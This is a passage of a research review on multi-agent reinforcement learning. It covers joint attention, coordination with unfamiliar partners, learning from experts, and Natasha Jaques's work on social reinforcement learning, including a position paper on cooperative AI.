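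Over 48 training runs, MATE scored 0.872 in self-play and 0.823 in cross-play, where chance is 0.2. During the seven steps of pointing, the two agents' attention gradually converged on one card, which both then picked. With familiar partners, MATE agents miss about one time in eight, while plain PPO agents never miss.

Benintendi and colleagues then removed one part of MATE at a time. Without other-play, the agents went back to fixed conventions, scoring perfectly in self-play and at chance in cross-play. Without the partner's attention map, they did no better than agents trained with other-play alone. With the map but without the object loss, they again scored at chance.

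Benintendi and colleagues conclude from the last result that a new partner can understand shared attention only if it is tied to objects. The test doesn't quite show this, because the object loss also trains each agent to follow its partner's attention, so removing the loss removes both that training and the tie to objects. A fairer test of the 2021 idea would have combined its reward with other-play and the partner's attention map, leaving out only the objects.

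### Foraging and cooking

Benintendi and colleagues also tested MATE in two established games, with 12 training runs each. In their version of Level-Based Foraging, two agents have 50 steps to collect eight apples, and they must work together to collect each one. Plain PPO scored 0.356 in self-play and 0.229 in cross-play, while MATE scored 0.460 and 0.446. MATE's lead in self-play gives some support to Lee and colleagues' original idea. Shared attention seems to help even familiar partners commit to the same target when several are equally good and time is short.

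The other game was OvercookedV2, in which agents cook and deliver dishes together. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) developed it after finding that the popular original, Overcooked, was a poor test of coordination with strangers. Separately trained agents often failed in Overcooked because a partner's slightly different habits put them in situations they had never seen, not because their conventions clashed. When the researchers began training episodes in more varied situations, the cross-play score on one kitchen layout rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200.

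Benintendi and colleagues used Demo Cook Simple, a layout of the new game. In it, only one cook can see the recipe, and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot.

| Method | Cross-play score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 104.2 | 17.8 |
| Other-play | 116.8 | 10.9 |
| High-entropy PPO | 125.3 | 14.4 |
| MATE | 132.2 | 3.0 |

MATE has the highest average, but its lead over high-entropy PPO is well within the margin of error, and its lead over other-play is not much larger than the error. In self-play it scored 143.3, below plain PPO's 167.6. MATE also has few chances to help in this game, because the cooks' fields of view overlap for only about 262 of the 400 steps, and the shared area then averages 11 of the 50 cells each cook can see.

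Centring each agent's view on the agent itself was a simpler change than MATE and made more difference. Gessler and colleagues had measured a cross-play score of 47 for other-play on this layout. Benintendi and colleagues raised it to 116.8 with the centred view, which made it harder for agents to form conventions about fixed places in the kitchen. Adding MATE raised the score by about 15 more points. Varied starting situations had also brought plain self-play agents to 112 in Gessler and colleagues' experiments, but Benintendi and colleagues did not include that method in their comparison.

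### How far the criticism reaches

The card game can't confirm Benintendi and colleagues' suspicion that the 2021 reward may even encourage arbitrary conventions. Plain PPO was already perfect in self-play and at chance in cross-play, so adding the reward could not improve self-play and could hardly make cross-play worse. The experiment does show that the reward fails to remove conventions, but Lee and colleagues did not design it for unfamiliar partners or claim that it would work with them.

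The 2021 agents also had no way to solve the card game with a stranger. An agent without its partner's attention map has no information about which card the partner favours, so the two can match only by luck or through a convention from training.

The 2021 games may leave less room for arbitrary choices. In Meetup, the reward favours the landmark closest to the group, and in StagHunt both agents can see the stag. The layouts also changed with every episode, which can help agents coordinate with new partners as well as adapt to new surroundings. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), including Jaques, found this effect with new partners in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. In one of their games, two agents must step onto different goal cells. Agents trained on a single layout coordinated poorly with partners from other training runs. Agents trained on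 random layouts scored 0.931 with new partners on an unseen layout, where a perfectly adapting agent would score 0.955.

Agents trained with the joint-attention reward might therefore do better with strangers in Meetup or StagHunt than they did in the card game. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Benintendi and colleagues tested this, since the 2026 comparison with the joint-attention reward covered only the card game.

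MATE needs an object detector during training, which is easy to supply for cards and apples but harder where nobody can list the relevant objects in advance. It also needs its partner's attention map during play, whereas the 2021 agents need one another's maps only in training. The unfamiliar partners in these experiments were MATE agents whose training differed only in the random seed, so they all produced the same kind of map. Benintendi and colleagues have not tried MATE with people, which would require replacing the attention map with an estimate of gaze.

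## Learning from experts and Jaques's wider research on social agents

Infants often share attention with people who know more than they do. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested their reward on social learning, in which agents learn by observing others in the same environment. They placed novices beside an agent that had already mastered the task. Jaques and other co-authors had recently found that ordinary reinforcement learning agents gain little from being near an expert.

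### Why watching an expert can teach a novice nothing

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with an agent that must pick up a key, open a door and walk through to a goal, and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. An expert in the same room does this repeatedly. The door closes after each passage, so the expert never makes the novice's task easier, but the novice sees events that random moves would rarely produce.

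A policy-gradient method, the family that PPO belongs to, adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{t} R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $R_t$ is the discounted reward that followed step $t$, and the other factor is the change in the weights that would make the chosen action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. If the novice doesn't reach the goal during the episode, every $R_t$ is zero and so is the sum, so its weights don't change even though it has seen the door open. In practice PPO compares the reward with what the agent expected, but this makes little difference here because a novice that has never earned a reward soon expects none.

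Methods that learn the value of each action have the same problem. If a novice never reaches the goal, the correct prediction is zero whether the door is open or shut, so training doesn't teach the network to distinguish the two.

Ndousse and colleagues' remedy gives the novice something to learn from at every step. Extra layers in its network predict the next observation, $\hat{s}_{t+1}$, from the current observation and the chosen action. Training then reduces the average error:

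$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \left| s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \right|$$

This loss measures the novice's prediction errors and doesn't depend on rewards. If the novice fails to predict that the door will open, training on that error changes layers that its policy also uses. To predict well, the network must also represent how the expert moves, since those movements change what the novice sees next. But the loss doesn't reward copying, so a novice that earns little by following another agent can learn to stop following it.

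### Novices that surpassed their experts

Ndousse and colleagues tested the predictive loss in Goal Cycle, a 13×13 grid with three identical goal tiles. An agent earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and 1 for each further tile in the right order, and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. The order is hidden, and agents have to find it anew in each episode. After the first tile, one of the other two is correct, so a random choice earns $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25$ points on average. Guessing is worthwhile only if the agent can use the result to collect later tiles. A beginner has not yet learned to do this, so stopping after one tile is safer.

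An agent can avoid mistakes from guessing by watching an expert. Each agent sees only 7×7 cells, but it can tell how well the others are doing by their colours. An agent turns from red to blue as it earns rewards and goes back to red after a mistake. Ndousse and colleagues added these colours because people and animals prefer to learn from those who seem successful.

Without the predictive loss, novices stopped after one tile in every run, for a return of 1, even when experts were present. Agents that had the loss but trained alone did the same. Novices with both the loss and the experts finished with higher scores than the experts in most of the five runs. These novices waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties for its mistakes, then followed it. The other runs tended to fail completely.

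Some of the benefit of predicting the next observation may come from having any training signal that doesn't depend on reward. Novices that had to reconstruct the current observation instead also learned from the experts, though less well.

Ndousse and colleagues then moved the agents, without further training, to three new environments with new experts: Goal Cycle with four tiles, a set of four rooms, and a maze. The social learners did better than agents trained alone and agents trained to imitate recorded expert actions. The imitators scored below the original experts in all three environments. In four-tile Goal Cycle, the original experts kept visiting the tiles in the wrong order and ended with large negative scores. The social learners had learned to take cues from competent agents nearby, and this skill transferred better than a fixed solution to the original task.

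Novices' ability to learn from experts depended on how they trained. They explored for themselves and did not rely on experts when there was no penalty for wrong tiles. Novices that always trained with experts present came to depend on them and did worse when alone. Ndousse and colleagues switched one such novice to training alone in three-quarters of its episodes. It kept its ability to learn from experts, and its solo scores rose above those of agents that had only trained alone.

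### Joint attention with an expert

Lee and colleagues tested their own remedy in the game TaskList, where an agent has to complete six steps in a fixed order: fetch a key, use it on a door, collect a ball, open a box, put the ball down and go to the goal. Two novices trained alongside one pre-trained expert. An agent can complete the task alone, so any benefit from having other agents present must come from something other than coordination.

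Even without the reward, attention-only agents learned faster beside the expert than alone, and adding it sped up learning further. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward guides the novices' focus towards the parts of the grid that matter for the task.

The policy-gradient formula shows how this could work. With the joint-attention reward, $R_t$ includes a score for matching attention, so it is no longer zero for a novice that has never reached the goal. If the expert attends to the key before picking it up, the reward favours actions that bring the novices' attention to the key too, but it doesn't specify what they should do with the key.

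The experiment does not establish that the expert's guidance made the novices learn faster. With three agents, the reward is summed over three pairs, so it also rewards the two novices for matching each other's attention. Aligning attention might help even if no agent knows the task. Lee and colleagues could have tested this by giving the reward to three novices, or by replacing the expert with an agent that moves at random. They report neither control, and compare only learning alone with learning beside an expert.

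It is also unclear why attention-only agents benefited from the expert when Ndousse and colleagues' plain agents did not. The TaskList agents saw the whole grid, so the expert was always in view. Lee and colleagues do not say whether each of the six steps earns a reward. If each does, novices would seldom face the zero-reward situation that makes watching useless. They also do not say whether a door the expert opens stays open for the novices, which would help them without any social learning.

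The joint-attention reward needs the expert's attention map during training, while the novices in Ndousse and colleagues' method had only their own limited view of the expert. So that method could in principle work with a human expert, or with a robot whose internal workings are private.

### A harder test in an open world

Neither method had been tested in a large environment where agents pursue many goals of their own. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) built one called Multi-Agent Craftax, which resembles a two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. Agents gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and try to stay alive. They earn a point for each of 22 achievements, such as placing a crafting table or collecting coal.

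Ye and colleagues trained new agents in a world shared with pre-trained experts. The experts were visible throughout in some runs, only for the first 50 steps of each episode in others, and never in the rest. Invisible experts still acted in the world and left their tools behind, so the comparison isolates the benefit of seeing them. The TaskList experiment did not isolate this benefit. The table gives the average number of achievements per episode. The experts averaged 15.84.

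| Experts visible | Without predictive loss | With predictive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.44 | not reported |
| For the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |

Ye and colleagues summarize the benefit as a cultural transmission score:

$$CT = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}}) - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

The three $A$ terms are the new agent's scores when the experts are visible throughout, for only the first 50 steps, and never. The experts' score is $E$. The result was −0.010 ± 0.080 with the predictive loss and −0.056 ± 0.083 without it, so seeing the experts brought no measurable benefit in either case.

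Ye and colleagues attribute this to the agents seldom staying within sight of one another. The predictive loss concerns agents in view, so agents learn little from it when no others are visible. A bonus for staying close kept the agents together but lowered their scores. The researchers suspect that following others leaves less time for exploring and collecting resources, and that agents trained with current methods learn too little from observation to make up for it.

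The test also left little room for improvement. Agents that never saw an expert scored 15.44, 0.40 below the experts. If the agents that did see experts had matched them exactly, the cultural transmission score would have been 0.025, far less than the margin of error. A comparison early in training would have been a better test of whether experts speed up learning. The predictive loss also differed, covering only the other players, because agents did worse when they also had to predict their own surroundings.

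The agents did benefit from one another's work. In a separate experiment without experts, when an agent used a crafting table, another agent had placed it more than 90 percent of the time. If four agents chose tables at random, the figure would be about 75 percent. An agent that finds a table can go straight to making tools, which may explain why groups reached some difficult achievements more often than single agents.

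Ye and colleagues did not test the joint-attention reward. It would need changes before they could, because it relies on agents seeing the whole grid, and in their setup each agent sees only a 7×9 window centred on itself.

### Social reinforcement learning

Jaques calls the wider programme social reinforcement learning. In a 2022 talk at Princeton, *Social Reinforcement Learning*, she noted that social learning helps humans and animals adapt, coordinate and develop complex behaviour, and asked whether it could do the same for AI. She founded the Social Reinforcement Learning lab at the University of Washington in 2024, and its stated focus is the same question.

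On the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, Jaques described three parts of her research programme. The first uses other agents in training to make an agent more robust. In PAIRED, for instance, an adversary learns to build environments that expose the gap in performance between two learners. The second is learning from people and other agents nearby, and the third is working with people, including those an agent has never met. Jaques argued that humans depend so much on social learning that they "discover almost nothing completely independently".

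She also distinguished social learning, which includes knowing whom to learn from and when, from indiscriminate imitation. A self-driving car should not copy every driver, since some drive badly, but it might benefit from copying others when it comes to a flooded underpass that its training never covered. Jaques and colleagues pursued this with PsiPhi-learning, a method that models other agents' behavior separately from their preferences. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI provides new insights into social learning*, a report on a 2022 panel, gives the example of an agent that prefers red apples. It can estimate how many red apples it would collect by acting like another agent, and copy that agent only if doing so would serve its own preference.

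The joint-attention reward gives a novice's attention map the same weight as an expert's. Ndousse and colleagues' agents come closer to the selectivity Jaques describes. In the maze, they still outperformed the comparison agents after two randomly moving agents joined the expert.

Jaques's later work moved away from attention maps. Most of the 2026 papers listed by the Social Reinforcement Learning lab are about language models, and no title from 2024 onwards mentions joint attention. Her current project trains language models that adapt to one another, to simulate how people might adapt to AI, according to *Natasha Jaques*, Schmidt Sciences' profile for a fellowship awarded in 2025.

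### Many kitchens and one partner

Jaques has continued to work on coordination with unfamiliar partners. Her study with Kunal Jha, Max Kleiman-Weiner and others, which found that varied layouts help agents cooperate with strangers in a simple grid game, also tested the idea in the cooking game Overcooked. The usual approach is to train an agent with many different partners. If $S$ is the score that two policies achieve together on layout $m$, this approach maximizes

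$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim P}\left[S(\pi_i, \pi_C, m)\right]$$

where $\pi_C$ is the agent's policy and $P$ is a population of partners. Jha and colleagues varied the layout instead and trained the agent only with a copy of itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[S(\pi_C, \pi_C, m)\right]$$

They call this cross-environment cooperation. Their program can generate about $10^{17}$ different kitchens, all of them solvable. They held back the five kitchens that researchers usually use and tested the agents there with partners from other training runs. The agents scored higher on average than rivals trained on those five. On 100 newly generated kitchens, two leading rival methods scored zero.

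Jha and colleagues argue that training in varied kitchens teaches agents general norms of cooperation, such as keeping out of a partner's way. Gessler and colleagues' finding about Overcooked suggests a simpler explanation, though both could be true. If agents that haven't trained together fail there mainly because they end up in situations they have never seen, then training in many kitchens would help by making fewer situations unfamiliar.

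Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The cross-environment agents scored higher with people than agents trained with a population of partners, but lower than E3T, a leading method that had trained on the same kitchens. People still rated the cross-environment agents as better partners, and the advantage over E3T was statistically significant for a version with extra training on the test kitchen. The cross-environment agents also collided with people less often. Jha and colleagues think that adapting to people in this way may also have lowered the agents' scores when the human played poorly.

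Jha and colleagues say in their introduction that people cooperate partly by "attending jointly to relevant objects". But their agents have no joint-attention reward and never use a partner's attention map, which makes the method easier to use with people than either the 2021 reward or MATE.

### AI trained as if it were alone

In their position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) extend the concern with other agents to AI development in general. They criticize three assumptions behind current training: that the world is independent of what the AI does, that conditions after release will match those in training, and that other agents can be treated as things to predict, although those agents can change their strategies in response.

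Trivedi and colleagues imagine three competing AI systems that reserve restaurant tables. Each makes phantom bookings to secure seats for its users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. People go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system has done its task well. Reinforcement learning training assumes fixed probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for what happens after each action. Once a policy $\pi$ is in use, others adapt to it, and they have more reason to do so the more it exploits old patterns. The probabilities then become $P_\pi(s' \mid s, a)$.

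Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements among the many that could persist. They argue that a system trained on the three assumptions, however capable, is unlikely to take part in this process well. They recommend testing systems with other parties that adapt to them.

The main text does not discuss joint attention, but like the 2021 paper, it treats the presence of other agents as something to build into training. The joint-attention experiments would only partly satisfy Trivedi and colleagues, because the agents adapt to one another during training but no partner keeps learning during the tests.

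Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable AI could not simply predict how others will adapt, because large-scale deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data, people change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting it, and the possible combinations of responses are too numerous to model. They add that even perfect prediction would not make it legitimate for an AI to impose an outcome, because people affected by a decision need ways to challenge it.

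The first part of this reply shows that prediction will be imperfect, but people and institutions also cooperate without foreseeing every response. The argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on the limits of prediction. Trivedi and colleagues connect it with cooperation by arguing that people resist or abandon arrangements they consider illegitimate. They report no experiment testing how often people would do so when an AI's decisions serve them well.
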